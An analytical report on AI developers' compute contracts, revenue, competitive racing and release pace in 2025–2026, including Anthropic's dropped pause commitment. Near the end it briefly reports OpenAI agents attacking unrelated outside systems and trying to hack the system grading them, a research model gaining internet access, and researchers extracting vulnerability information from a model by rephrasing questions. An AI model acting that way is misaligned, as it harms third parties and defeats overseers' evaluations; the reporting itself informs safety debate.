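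Altman's evidence was also about the present, but most of the spending was for 2028 and later. A company that is short of compute with two gigawatts might still have too much with thirty. Whether a shortage or a surplus is more likely depends on the size of the order, and Altman did not explain in the post why $1.4 trillion was the right amount.

He did accept that the bet could fail. "If we screw up and can't fix it, we should fail," he wrote in the post, quoted by CIOL, adding that taxpayers should not bail OpenAI out. This is a fair answer to the worry about public money, but suppliers such as Oracle would share the loss, and a chief executive who counted their share in full would order less.

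By July 2026, Altman thought even OpenAI had "badly undershot" on compute because he "got psyched out by the financial markets" (Podcast Alpha, 2026, *Sam Altman Admits OpenAI Undershot Compute*). Anthropic had also run short of compute by then. Demand was near the top of the range Amodei had thought possible, so a larger order would have paid off in 2026, but he may still have been right to guard against low demand.

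### OpenAI's "code red"

Two days before Amodei spoke at DealBook, Altman sent OpenAI's staff a memo declaring a "code red". Google had released Gemini 3 about two weeks earlier and added it to its search engine the day it was released. Altman wrote in the memo, "We are at a critical time for ChatGPT" (Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*, citing a report by The Information).

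ChatGPT was still far ahead, with more than 800 million weekly users, but Google was gaining. Its Gemini app had grown from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million. Using preliminary data, Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford (2025) reported in *Inside OpenAI’s fragile lead in the AI race* that visits to Gemini's website rose 14.3% in November to 1.35 billion, while visits to ChatGPT's slipped to 5.84 billion. A former OpenAI researcher told them that if Google's models became clearly better, OpenAI would lose the business customers who build on its models, and that Google might also take its subscribers by offering Gemini for free.

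OpenAI moved staff to ChatGPT and postponed other work. Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a ‘code red’* lists the postponed projects as advertising, AI agents for health and shopping, and a personal assistant called Pulse. Keegan's *OpenAI races to release updated ChatGPT in response to Gemini* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Altman also told teams to pause work on the video app Sora and the company's pursuit of artificial general intelligence.

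The main events followed quickly:

- **1 December:** Altman declares the code red and promises a new reasoning model the following week.
- **11 December:** OpenAI releases GPT-5.2, less than a month after GPT-5.1.
- **16 December:** It releases a new image generator to compete with Google's popular Nano Banana.
- **Late January:** The planned end of the code red, after eight weeks, with a second large product update.

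OpenAI's code reds were less alarming than the name suggests. The company had declared them before, including one after DeepSeek's success in early 2025, and its research chief, Mark Chen, told Bloomberg that they served to focus effort on one topic (*OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says*, 2025). In the full interview with Kantrowitz, *Sam Altman on OpenAI’s Plan to Win*, Altman called them "relatively low stakes" and compared them to acting early in a pandemic. He also said that Gemini 3 had done less damage than he had feared.

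It is hard to tell whether the code red made OpenAI release GPT-5.2 sooner. Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, said that the extra resources had helped but had not determined the date. OpenAI had been building the model for many months, and outside customers had been testing it for several weeks, so a version of it existed before the memo (Kahn, *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, 2025). But those customers were checking whether GPT-5.2 was useful, so their testing doesn't show how long OpenAI spent looking for dangers. Simo denied that the company had rushed the release and said the model was safer than its predecessors (Axios, *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble*, 2025).

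### Money or users?

The code red was arguably a response to financial pressure. OpenAI was counting on raising another $100 billion, and Altman had warned staff of "temporary economic headwinds" in a memo the week before. To pay for $1.4 trillion of compute, the company needed ChatGPT to keep growing, and investors might have hesitated if Google had taken the lead.

OpenAI delayed advertising and shopping to improve ChatGPT, though, which is evidence against an immediate need for cash. Both were among the main ways it planned to earn more from ChatGPT, and a company struggling to pay next quarter's bills would have hurried them. OpenAI could afford to wait because the largest payments for its compute were still years away.

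Pressure from investors is harder to rule out. A developer that wants to impress investors before a funding round would also protect its user numbers and its reputation for having the best model, even at the cost of some revenue. The oil companies that rushed to finish wells before renegotiating their loans did something similar. OpenAI's decision to set aside long-term research in favour of products close to release fits that pattern, but a company worried only about losing users to Google would have done the same.

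Rivalry is the better explanation. Google had declared its own code red in 2022 without any need for outside money, and OpenAI had reacted the same way to DeepSeek early in 2025, before it signed most of its large compute contracts. The commitments probably made falling behind worse for OpenAI, which makes a race more dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model, but OpenAI had reason to hurry even without them.

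Amodei used the episode to praise his own company's approach. "We don't have to do any code reds," he said at DealBook, as the newsletter Sources reports, crediting Anthropic's focus on businesses. Anthropic was also ahead in that market, with a 40% share against 27% for OpenAI and 21% for Google, according to estimates by the investment firm Menlo Ventures, though Menlo is an investor in Anthropic and OpenAI disputes the figures. A company that leads its market has less need to declare a code red, regardless of how much compute it has ordered. *Anthropic was supposed to be a 'safe' alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Amodei conceded two months later, in the interview with Patel, that Anthropic was under commercial pressure too.

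## March to September 2026: Anthropic runs short of compute and buys more

Amodei had been cautious to protect Anthropic in case revenue came in low. Instead, revenue in early 2026 was far higher than he had expected, and by April the company was rationing its products. It then bought more compute, and by September journalists put its deals at up to $517 billion.

### Ahead of every forecast

Amodei had said in December that he didn't know whether the figure for 2026 would be $20 billion or $50 billion. If he meant run-rate revenue at the end of the year, steady growth from $9 billion to those figures would look like the first two paths below. The third path shows another year of tenfold growth.

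| | Path to $20 billion | Path to $50 billion | Tenfold growth | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early April | $11 billion | $14 billion | $16 billion | over $30 billion |
| End of May | $13 billion | $18 billion | $23 billion | over $47 billion |
| Early September | $15 billion | $28 billion | $42 billion | over $65 billion |
| Mid-November | $18 billion | $40 billion | $67 billion | about $70 billion |

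On 6 May, Amodei told a developer conference that Anthropic had planned to grow about tenfold in 2026 but was growing at a rate that could make it 80 times as big, according to a New York Times report quoted by Parekh in *AI*. He said he hoped that pace wouldn't continue because it was "too hard to handle". The 80-fold figure extrapolates from a single quarter. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) explains that revenue tripling every quarter grows about 80-fold in a year.

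Growth slowed, and by November Anthropic was roughly where tenfold annual growth would have put it. A forecast that extended the old trend would have been nearly right for the year but badly wrong for the spring. At a tenfold pace, Anthropic would have reached $30 billion in July, so demand came about three months earlier than the trend implied.

If Amodei was forecasting run-rate revenue, his range was too low, since its top was little more than half of what the trend implied for December. If he meant revenue for the calendar year, the total will probably be close to $50 billion, the top of his range. Anthropic may also have hoped for tenfold growth but ordered compute for slower growth, because its rule was to prepare for a 10th percentile outcome.

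### Rationing, and a memo to investors

Axios reported in April that Anthropic's paying customers were hitting usage limits and outages. Anthropic capped usage at peak hours and, according to a person familiar with the matter, scheduled its training around those hours. In its announcement of a deal with Amazon that month, Anthropic acknowledged that growth had hurt reliability for free users and several paid plans.

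When Anthropic capped usage, OpenAI said it would double its own limits. OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, grew from two million weekly users to three million in under a month. Some of the new users may have come from Anthropic, but demand for coding tools was rising everywhere. Anthropic's run-rate revenue more than tripled between December and early April, so it was gaining business much faster than it was losing it.

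On 8 April, OpenAI sent its investors a memo with the subject line "Compute is the ballgame", which taekim reviewed. It compared OpenAI's capacity with OpenAI's own estimates for Anthropic:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic, as estimated by OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 1.9 gigawatts | 1.4 gigawatts |
| End of 2026 | | 3 to 4 gigawatts |
| End of 2027 | | 7 to 8 gigawatts |
| 2030 | 30 gigawatts (planned) | |

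OpenAI had already identified more than 8 gigawatts of the capacity it planned for 2030. It told investors that its lead was "widening" and that compute was "now a product constraint". Around the same time, it called Anthropic's failure to buy enough compute a "strategic misstep", as GeekWire reported.

Anthropic's outages supported the point about product constraints. OpenAI's claim of a widening lead was weaker, because it compared OpenAI's own plans with its guesses about a competitor that was still signing contracts. Epoch AI cited outside forecasts that each company would have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026. Even by OpenAI's figures, Anthropic already had almost three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity in 2025, which is more than both companies' descriptions of their differences suggested.

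It isn't clear that Anthropic's spending discipline won over investors. Axios cited a Bloomberg report that demand for OpenAI's shares had weakened because Anthropic had shown discipline while OpenAI spent heavily. But Anthropic's revenue had also just tripled, which would have appealed to investors regardless of how much it spent on compute.

Caution also helped Anthropic's profits for a while. In the second quarter, it earned $11.6 billion in revenue and spent $5.6 billion on compute, according to Forlini. Subtracting these figures from its half-year totals gives first-quarter revenue of about $4.7 billion and compute costs of about $3.3 billion, so compute fell from roughly 71% of revenue to 48%. Amodei had predicted this, arguing that AI companies make profits when they underestimate demand.

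### The contracts

Anthropic announced three large deals within a month:

| Supplier | Announced | Price | Capacity | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google and Broadcom | 6 April | Not announced | About 3.5 gigawatts through Broadcom, from 2027 | Google's minimum payments are owed regardless of use |
| Amazon | 20 April | Over $100 billion in ten years | Up to 5 gigawatts, with nearly 1 by the end of 2026 | Minimum payments are owed regardless of use |
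| SpaceX | 6 May | $1.25 billion a month to May 2029 | Over 300 megawatts within a month | Either side can leave on 90 days' notice |

Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, called the Google and Broadcom deal "a continuation of our disciplined approach" and the company's largest commitment so far (Anthropic, 2026). The 3.5-gigawatt figure comes from a Broadcom filing quoted in CRN's *Broadcom Signs Anthropic, Google TPU ‘Groundbreaking’ Deals To Drive AI Capacity*. Tom's Hardware reported that Anthropic's use of this capacity depends on its continued commercial success. This condition protects Broadcom more than Anthropic, because if business goes badly, Anthropic would get less compute but may still owe other payments.

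The Amazon deal followed two weeks later. Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) interpreted it as a signal that Anthropic was ready to spend heavily. Rao's description could still be accurate. A company that buys what it could afford in a bad year should buy more after its revenue triples, because it can then afford more even in a bad year.

Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, found in the prospectus that Anthropic can end its cloud agreements with Amazon, Google and Microsoft only if the supplier seriously breaches them and fails to fix the breach. Its minimum commitment to Amazon runs until 2036.

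None of this capacity could arrive immediately, and most of Google's was at least nine months away. SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis was already running and gave Anthropic access to more than 220,000 Nvidia chips within weeks. On the day of the SpaceX deal, Anthropic doubled the five-hour limits on its coding tool, Claude Code, and removed the peak-hour cuts for individual subscribers.

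Under the original SpaceX contract, Anthropic was committed to paying at most $7.5 billion of the nearly $45 billion total. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) reports in *Anthropic and SpaceX* that neither side could give notice for the first three months. After that, either could leave with 90 days' notice, so Anthropic owed about six months of rent. The two companies later enlarged the deal to about $3.1 billion a month and moved the first possible notice to January 2027, which made the contract less flexible as Anthropic came to rely on it.

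Anthropic appears to have paid a lot for that flexibility and speed. The original rent covered about 325,000 chips, including some at the newer Colossus 2. If they all drew as much power as those at Colossus 1, Anthropic was renting about 0.44 gigawatts for $15 billion a year, or $34 billion per gigawatt. In February, Amodei had put the cost of a gigawatt at $10 billion to $15 billion a year. Newer chips draw more power, which would lower the $34 billion estimate, but probably not by half. Epoch AI also thought Anthropic might be paying a large premium.

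### Renting from a rival

SpaceX competed with Anthropic through its own model, Grok. Elon Musk had earlier called Anthropic's AI "misanthropic and evil", according to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*. After the deal, he wrote that he had spent time with Anthropic's team and that nobody had "set off my evil detector". He also said SpaceX had already moved its training to Colossus 2.

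SpaceX also had technical reasons for renting out Colossus 1. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had trouble linking the site to two other campuses more than ten miles away. The site also had an ageing network and a mixture of chip generations. By one account Parekh cites, it achieved only 11% utilisation when training Grok, compared with 40% or more at other developers. Utilisation here is the share of the chips' theoretical power that does useful work, so the figure doesn't mean 89% of them were idle.

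SpaceX had already paid for the chips, and $15 billion a year in rent was a good reason to share them. Its prospectus described the contract as a way to "monetize unused compute capacity", according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*. Refusing might not have held Anthropic back for long, since Anthropic could have looked for compute elsewhere. The short notice period, which Musk said SpaceX had asked for, also let SpaceX take the chips back if it found a better use for them.

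According to Udinmwen (2026), in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*, by November SpaceX was making more than half its money by renting compute to Anthropic and Google, while Musk sidelined internal projects such as Grok Imagine. Google was paying $920 million a month, and from 2027 it too could end its contract on 90 days' notice, according to Kowalski (2026), in *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute*. While renting chips from SpaceX, a competitor, Google was also supplying chips to another competitor.

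The big cloud companies support several competing AI developers. GeekWire noted that two months before its April deal with Anthropic, Amazon had invested $50 billion in OpenAI and signed a $100 billion cloud contract with it. Microsoft also backs both companies. Zinner reports that Amazon will provide up to $15 billion more in financing as Anthropic reaches agreed levels of computing capacity, so Anthropic can get this money partly by using more of Amazon's product.

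The models of racing described earlier assume that competitors each use their own resources. A company that rents compute to a competitor, as SpaceX does to Anthropic, has less reason to fear that competitor's success. If Anthropic's models are better, SpaceX loses customers for Grok, but Anthropic is better able to pay for the compute it rents. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, this amounts to lower enmity, which makes the race safer.

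Renting can also speed up the race, because a follower that rents out its data centre gives the leader more chips and puts machines to work that the follower could not use well itself. In Fudenberg and colleagues' model of a patent race, by contrast, the leader can relax once the follower gives up. SpaceX was helping a competitor but hasn't given up, as it was also training Grok 5 at Colossus 2, according to the prospectus extract published by Willison (2026).

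Renting compute from rivals also makes Anthropic vulnerable. According to Forlini, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs" and might learn things from its orders that help them compete. A rival that can end its supply contract on 90 days' notice could slow Anthropic down without building a better model.

### OpenAI and the cloud companies keep buying

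In February, OpenAI told investors to expect about $600 billion of spending through 2030. If that was a real cut from Altman's earlier figure of $1.4 trillion, OpenAI soon changed course.

By July, OpenAI expected to spend about $750 billion on compute through 2030. Hess (2026) described this as an attempt to gain an edge in the contest for computing power, in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*. According to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, a presentation from the same month put the figure at $856 billion. OpenAI also lowered its cash burn forecast to $278 billion, so it must have expected more revenue, lower costs elsewhere or both.

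东方财富网's *6000亿美元→7500亿美元 OpenAI被曝大幅提高算力支出预测* (2026) attributes the increase in OpenAI's projected compute spending partly to new deals with cloud companies and partly to OpenAI's efforts to build more of its own data centres after setbacks at Stargate. These setbacks therefore changed who would build the data centres but didn't reduce OpenAI's planned spending.

The larger companies didn't restrain their spending either. In February, Meta planned capital expenditure of up to $135 billion for 2026, and by July its planned range was $125 billion to $145 billion, according to Matsuoka (2026), in *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030*. Meta was also setting up a business to rent out computing capacity. Epoch AI found that the big cloud companies had been raising their capital expenditure by about 70% a year and were planning similar growth for 2026.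 Amazon and Google would spend some of that money on equipment for Anthropic.

### $517 billion and $750 billion

On 6 September, The Information reported that Anthropic had signed deals worth up to $517 billion in eleven months. Nine months earlier, Anthropic had told investors it would spend $180 billion renting servers through 2029. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, compared the $517 billion with OpenAI's $750 billion.

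Reporters calculated the $517 billion by adding up announced and previously reported deals:

| Supplier | Value counted | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Google | Over $300 billion | 11 gigawatts over roughly ten years |
| Lambda and Nscale | About $80 billion | At least 0.46 gigawatts over six years |
| Fluidstack | $50 billion | Data centres in Texas and New York |
| SpaceX | Up to $45 billion | Through May 2029, with a 90-day exit |
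| Microsoft | At least $30 billion | About one gigawatt |

These come to about $505 billion, nearly all of the total. The list mixes minimum payments with maximum ones, and it includes three years of rent to SpaceX that Anthropic could mostly avoid. OpenAI's $750 billion is a forecast of its spending through 2030, whether or not that spending is under contract. The two figures cover different periods and count different things, so the gap between them doesn't show which company is bolder.

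The dollar total in the Anthropic estimate is also low for the capacity it covers. The deals cover at least 14.8 gigawatts, which would cost $150 billion to $220 billion a year at Amodei's February prices. Running all of it for four years would cost more than the estimated $517 billion. Much of the capacity won't arrive for years, and some is optional, so the total is better understood as the announced price of reserving compute than as the cost of using all of it.

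Anthropic now had more revenue than OpenAI, and its compute plan still looked more cautious relative to revenue. The $517 billion plan was about eight times Anthropic's run-rate revenue of $65 billion, while OpenAI's $750 billion plan was about nineteen times its $40 billion. The comparison is rough because the companies calculate revenue differently.

### Was it a mistake to wait?

Taekim argued in April that Altman had been right and that Anthropic would suffer for underestimating demand. The shortage did upset customers, led Anthropic to rent chips at high prices and probably delayed some research. But it was not ruinous, since Anthropic overtook OpenAI in run-rate revenue with less compute. Nobody knows how much more Anthropic would have sold without usage limits.

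Buying more compute might not have prevented a shortage. 鲍 and 张 report in *报道：OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元* that an unnamed person told the New York Times in September that OpenAI still felt very short of compute. Most of the capacity in OpenAI's contracts with Oracle was still under development, so it could not yet ease the shortage.

The spring shortage is also weak evidence about whether Amodei was right in December, because his argument was about capacity for 2027. Given its lead times, Anthropic had to order most of its capacity for April 2026 between October 2024 and April 2025. It was then earning a small fraction of $30 billion, so ordering enough capacity for that much revenue would have been reckless, and few suppliers or investors would have supported it.

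His caution was therefore reasonable given what Anthropic knew when it placed the orders. The range he gave in December is harder to defend if he meant run-rate revenue, but the company adjusted within about four months by signing much larger contracts.

A more flattering interpretation is that Anthropic found a cheaper way to take the same risk, by letting other companies build capacity and renting it once customers had arrived. Suppose capacity costs 2.5 times as much when rented late. A developer that waits pays this higher price only if it needs the capacity, so waiting costs less on average if the chance of needing it is below 40%. Waiting therefore makes sense for the last part of an order, which is useful only if demand is exceptionally high, but not for capacity that the developer will almost certainly use.

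The SpaceX contract fits this idea well, since Anthropic signed it after the demand had appeared and could soon leave the contract. The Amazon and Google contracts don't, because they commit Anthropic to minimum payments for years. The Lambda and Nscale deals, at up to $29 billion per gigawatt each year, suggest that late buyers also paid more when they couldn't leave so easily. Prices had risen for everyone. Epoch AI estimated that renting a chip for an hour cost about 30% more than at the start of the year.

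Matsuoka calculates that running newly bought chips in 2026 cost 3.2 times as much as running older chips that were already paid off, largely because memory had become expensive. The comparison leaves out the original price of the older chips, so it overstates how much more companies paid by waiting to buy. But it shows why companies with older data centres could rent them out profitably.

Waiting also worked for Anthropic only because SpaceX had built more computing capacity than it needed. If SpaceX had been as careful as Anthropic, Colossus 1 might not have been available, and if every developer waited for spare capacity, there would be none to rent.

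### Did any rival spend less?

No large rival is known to have reduced its spending because Anthropic was careful. OpenAI's forecast rose after February, Meta's plan had risen by July, and the big cloud companies kept expanding. OpenAI used Anthropic's smaller capacity to persuade investors that OpenAI's own spending was wise. Nothing in these companies' plans suggests that they would have spent more if Anthropic had ordered more in 2025, though they might have.

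If Anthropic's discipline influenced OpenAI, it most plausibly did so through investors. If they rewarded Anthropic for discipline, OpenAI had a reason to appear more disciplined too. Altman's remark in July that he had been "psyched out by the financial markets" suggests that investors' doubts did restrain OpenAI. But people had questioned OpenAI's commitments since the previous autumn, before Amodei's speech, and Altman did not mention Anthropic's example.

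Restraint is also less useful when chips are scarce. 鲍 and 张 report that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said supply could meet only about 70% of demand. If one developer declines chips, a supplier in that position can sell them to another, perhaps at a slightly lower price. By ordering less in 2025, Anthropic probably left more chips for its competitors and did little to reduce the total sold.

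## February to November 2026: did money hurry releases?

Anthropic sped up its releases the most in 2026, although by then it was taking in more cash than it spent. OpenAI sped up less, despite losing about four times as much as Anthropic in 2025. This suggests that the need for money is not the main reason developers release models quickly.

### How often they released flagships

The table lists each company's main releases since 2024, leaving out smaller models and those made only for coding. For Google it lists only new generations, because Google updates each generation in many sizes.

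| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Claude 3 Opus (4 March), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (20 June), upgraded 3.5 Sonnet (22 October) | GPT-4o (13 May), o1-preview (12 September), o1 (5 December) | Gemini 1.5 (15 February), Gemini 2.0 (11 December) |
| 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (24 February), Opus 4 (22 May), Opus 4.1 (5 August), Sonnet 4.5 (29 September), Opus 4.5 (24 November) | GPT-4.5 (27 February), o3 (16 April), GPT-5 (7 August), GPT-5.1 (12 November), GPT-5.2 (11 December) | Gemini 2.5 (25 March), Gemini 3 (18 November) |
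| 2026 | Opus 4.6 (5 February), Opus 4.7 (April), Opus 4.8 (28 May), Fable 5 (June), Opus 5 (24 July), Fable 5.1 (1 September), Opus 5.5 (22 September), Fable 5.2 (9 November) | GPT-5.4 (5 March), GPT-5.5 (23 April), GPT-5.6 (before September), GPT-6 Astra (3 September), GPT-6.2 Astra (mid-November) | Gemini 4 (autumn) |

These dates give the following average intervals, counting each interval in the year it ended:

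| Average days between releases | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 116 | 80 | 44 |
| OpenAI | 103 | 74 | 68 |
| Google (new generations only) | 300 | 171 | over 310 |

Part of Anthropic's increase comes from selling two lines of top models, Opus and the more capable Fable, which it introduced in June and updates separately. But Opus releases alone also sped up, from one every 93 days on average in 2025 to one every 60 days in 2026. OpenAI's average depends on what counts as a flagship. Including GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from February, would lower it to 57 days, which is still a smaller change than Anthropic's.

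A chart that spread online in September made the pace look faster by combining OpenAI's and Anthropic's releases. According to 新智元's *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), it showed the interval between major models falling from 73 days in 2023 to 18 in 2026. Each company on its own was releasing about half as often.

Frequent releases don't necessarily mean fast progress. 钛媒体's *从“交卷”到“交差”，大模型撞上“发布膨胀”* argued in November that releases had become a performance target and did more for companies' accounts than for their models' abilities. A developer under pressure from investors might well divide the same progress into more releases. If so, financial pressure would affect how often developers release models but have little effect on how fast the models improve.

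### Do the companies' finances explain the difference?

Losses don't explain which developers sped up their releases in 2026. OpenAI had the largest losses in 2025, but the interval between its releases barely changed the next year. Anthropic's costs exceeded its revenue by only about $5 billion in 2025, yet it sped up most in 2026, when its cash position was much better. Google paid for its models out of profits throughout.

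Spending commitments fit the pattern better, since Anthropic's grew enormously in the first half of 2026. But its revenue grew about as fast, and most of the payments were years away. With only three companies and a few years of data, the match could also be a coincidence.

Another possibility is that Anthropic hurried to impress the investors who would buy its shares. It had filed confidentially for a stock market listing by June, and CNBC reported in September that competition between Anthropic and OpenAI was especially intense because both were planning to go public. If Anthropic had behaved like the oil companies that rushed to finish wells before renegotiating their loans, its releases should have come closer together before its shares began trading in November. It released Fable 5.2 that month, but 48 days after Opus 5.5, a longer gap than the previous two (39 and 21 days).

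### AI-written code and more chips

Developers instead say they are moving quickly because AI now does much of the work of building AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly for this reason. By Anthropic's estimate, Claude led less than 1% of the company's AI research and development in February, 12% in May and 26% in August.

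Anthropic's release dates support this only weakly. Opus 5 came 57 days after Opus 4.8, and Opus 5.5 came 60 days after Opus 5, so the interval didn't shrink while Claude's share of the research was doubling. The improvement from one model to the next may have grown, but release dates can't show that.

In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind chief Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) connects self-improvement to Google's launch of four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks. The share of code changes in which AI did roughly three-quarters or more of the work rose from 44% in April to 91% in September.

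However, those four models belong to one generation, which arrived more than ten months after Gemini 3. Engineers still had to guide or contribute to about 88% of code changes. According to Decrypt, Google DeepMind had reported in October that AI had not significantly sped up its progress, and had credited the unusually strong result of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and organisational investment. Faster coding helps less when a project is waiting for chips or a decision on which experiment to run.

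More compute, rather than financial pressure, could explain some of the speed-up. Alphabet planned to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure in 2026. Anthropic was rationing its products in April, began using SpaceX's chips in May and released Fable 5 widely in June. The order of events suggests the new chips helped, though Anthropic also spent those weeks adding safeguards.

### Customers who switch quickly

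Customers in software development now adopt new models almost as soon as they appear. *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release them* (Cawley, 2026) reports data from Vercel, which hosts websites and connects software to AI models. A model's half-life on Vercel's service was six weeks, and most traffic went to models less than two months old.

If usage halves every six weeks, a model keeps 48% of its original usage after 44 days (Anthropic's average interval) but only 27% after 80 days. A developer that waits longer between releases therefore risks losing more usage, regardless of how much it owes. These percentages overstate the loss, though, because a customer who moves from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 is still Anthropic's customer. Frequent releases are also one reason the half-life is so short.

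Launch dates are more direct evidence of rivalry. Anthropic and OpenAI released models on the same day twice in 2026. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex came out on 5 February, and Opus 5.5 and two cheaper versions of GPT-6 came out on 22 September. 新智元 notes that both companies also cut prices in September, Anthropic by 40% and OpenAI by half. If each company had picked working days at random, they would have been expected to share about 0.25 launch dates. This suggests that they time their launches with each other in mind. Such timing can move a release by days, but it doesn't show that they shortened months of testing.

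August was quiet, and on the 19th Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the industry to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake. Two weeks later, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all released models within three days. Altman's explanation to CNBC was roughly that everyone was back from summer vacation, though he also said that all the companies were speeding up.

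### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause

The best evidence that competition weakened a developer's restraint in 2026 is a change to Anthropic's safety policy. Since 2023, the company had promised to stop training more capable models if its safety measures fell behind. On 24 February 2026, it published a version without that unilateral commitment. It promised instead to publish regular risk reports and to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts. It would consider delaying development only if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

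Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that Anthropic would help no one by stopping while its competitors pressed ahead. By that reasoning, stopping would let the least careful developers set the pace and leave Anthropic unable to do safety research on the best models. Kaplan denied that the company had given in to commercial incentives.

Chris Painter of METR, which evaluates AI models, had read a draft and thought it showed that methods for assessing and reducing risk weren't keeping up with the models. He also worried that without a fixed point at which a company must stop, danger could grow gradually without setting off an alarm. In November, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety cited the decision in calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and accused it of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first.

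Kaplan's argument and the critics' are compatible. A pause by one company may achieve little, as Kaplan said, but a promise to pause is useful mainly because it binds a company when stopping is expensive. Anthropic dropped its promise just as stopping was becoming expensive. It had raised $30 billion that month, so a need for cash is a poor explanation for the decision. Fear of falling behind, the reason Kaplan gave, is a better one.

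The new conditions have some support in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where a leader can be more careful as its lead grows. But the company judges for itself whether they apply. In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*. Under this policy, a company that rates the risk as low doesn't have to slow down, however far ahead it is.

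### Models held back and training paused

Developers also delayed or stopped work several times in 2026:

| When | What happened | What came before it |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected companies | It found the model was very good at discovering software flaws |
| June | Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline | The US government barred foreign nationals from using them |
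| August | Anthropic kept a stronger model, "Model 2", for its own use | It called the model exploratory |
| August | OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra | It couldn't rule out critical hacking abilities |
| 18 August | OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error | Its agents had attacked outside systems |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model gained limited internet access |

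The companies don't appear to have disclosed what any of this cost. Withholding Mythos Preview probably cost Anthropic little, since it couldn't fully serve its existing customers in April and would have struggled to offer a large new model to everyone.

Anthropic's decision not to release Model 2 is weak evidence of restraint. The company told Axios that it trains many experimental models it never intends to release. It gave no safety reason for withholding this one, and said it wasn't slowing development in general. Its staff were using Model 2 heavily for coding and for generating data, so the model could help build the next one without earning anything from customers. The decision is still evidence against an urgent need for revenue, because a company desperate for sales would have tried to sell the model.

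OpenAI delayed Astra for safety reasons, but only briefly. It released the model on 3 September, within weeks of the reports that it was slowing down. OpenAI was losing more money than Anthropic, so it had more reason to hurry if losses influenced release dates.

The September pause is stronger evidence. OpenAI spent about $53 million a day on research and development in 2025 and had planned to spend far more on compute in 2026, so stopping all its research for eleven days would have cost well over half a billion dollars. The actual cost was probably much smaller, because the pause covered only the most capable models and OpenAI could have used some of the chips for other research or for customers. Delaying the next model might have cost it more than idle chips.

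OpenAI still released the two cheaper GPT-6 models on the third day of the pause. A pause in training doesn't stop a company from selling what it has already built, which makes it easier for a developer with large spending commitments to accept. There is no sign that the pause slowed competitors, since Anthropic launched Opus 5.5 the same day.

Accidents prompted both of OpenAI's pauses. The most serious was an attack connected with Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei describes a swarm of OpenAI's agents that attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system grading them. After such an accident, continuing may cost a company more than stopping, even if its only goal is profit, because customers and regulators might lose confidence in it.

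Governments can also impose delays that no one could predict from a developer's finances. Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline on 12 June under a government order, while it was preparing its listing. *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) quotes the analyst David Linthicum, who thought OpenAI might now hesitate to release its next model. According to the media reports it cites, the order followed tests by researchers at Amazon, which both invests in Anthropic and competes with it. The researchers had got information about software vulnerabilities from Fable by rephrasing their questions.

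### Proposals to slow down together

Several proposals in 2026 called for AI companies to slow down together, since none wanted to do so alone. On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Many signatories worked for companies that could have slowed down on their own, so their appeal to the government suggests they thought competition would prevent those companies from doing so.

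Amodei took up the idea in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September. He wrote that a race to the bottom, "spurred by commercial incentives", could make AI's risks worse. He proposed three steps:

1. Each developer gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
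3. Democratic governments try to reach similar agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, which costs little compared with slowing down. Amodei argued that a coordinated approach would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and hoped to gain an extra year or two. Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis were among those who supported the call. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) described the call as gaining traction.

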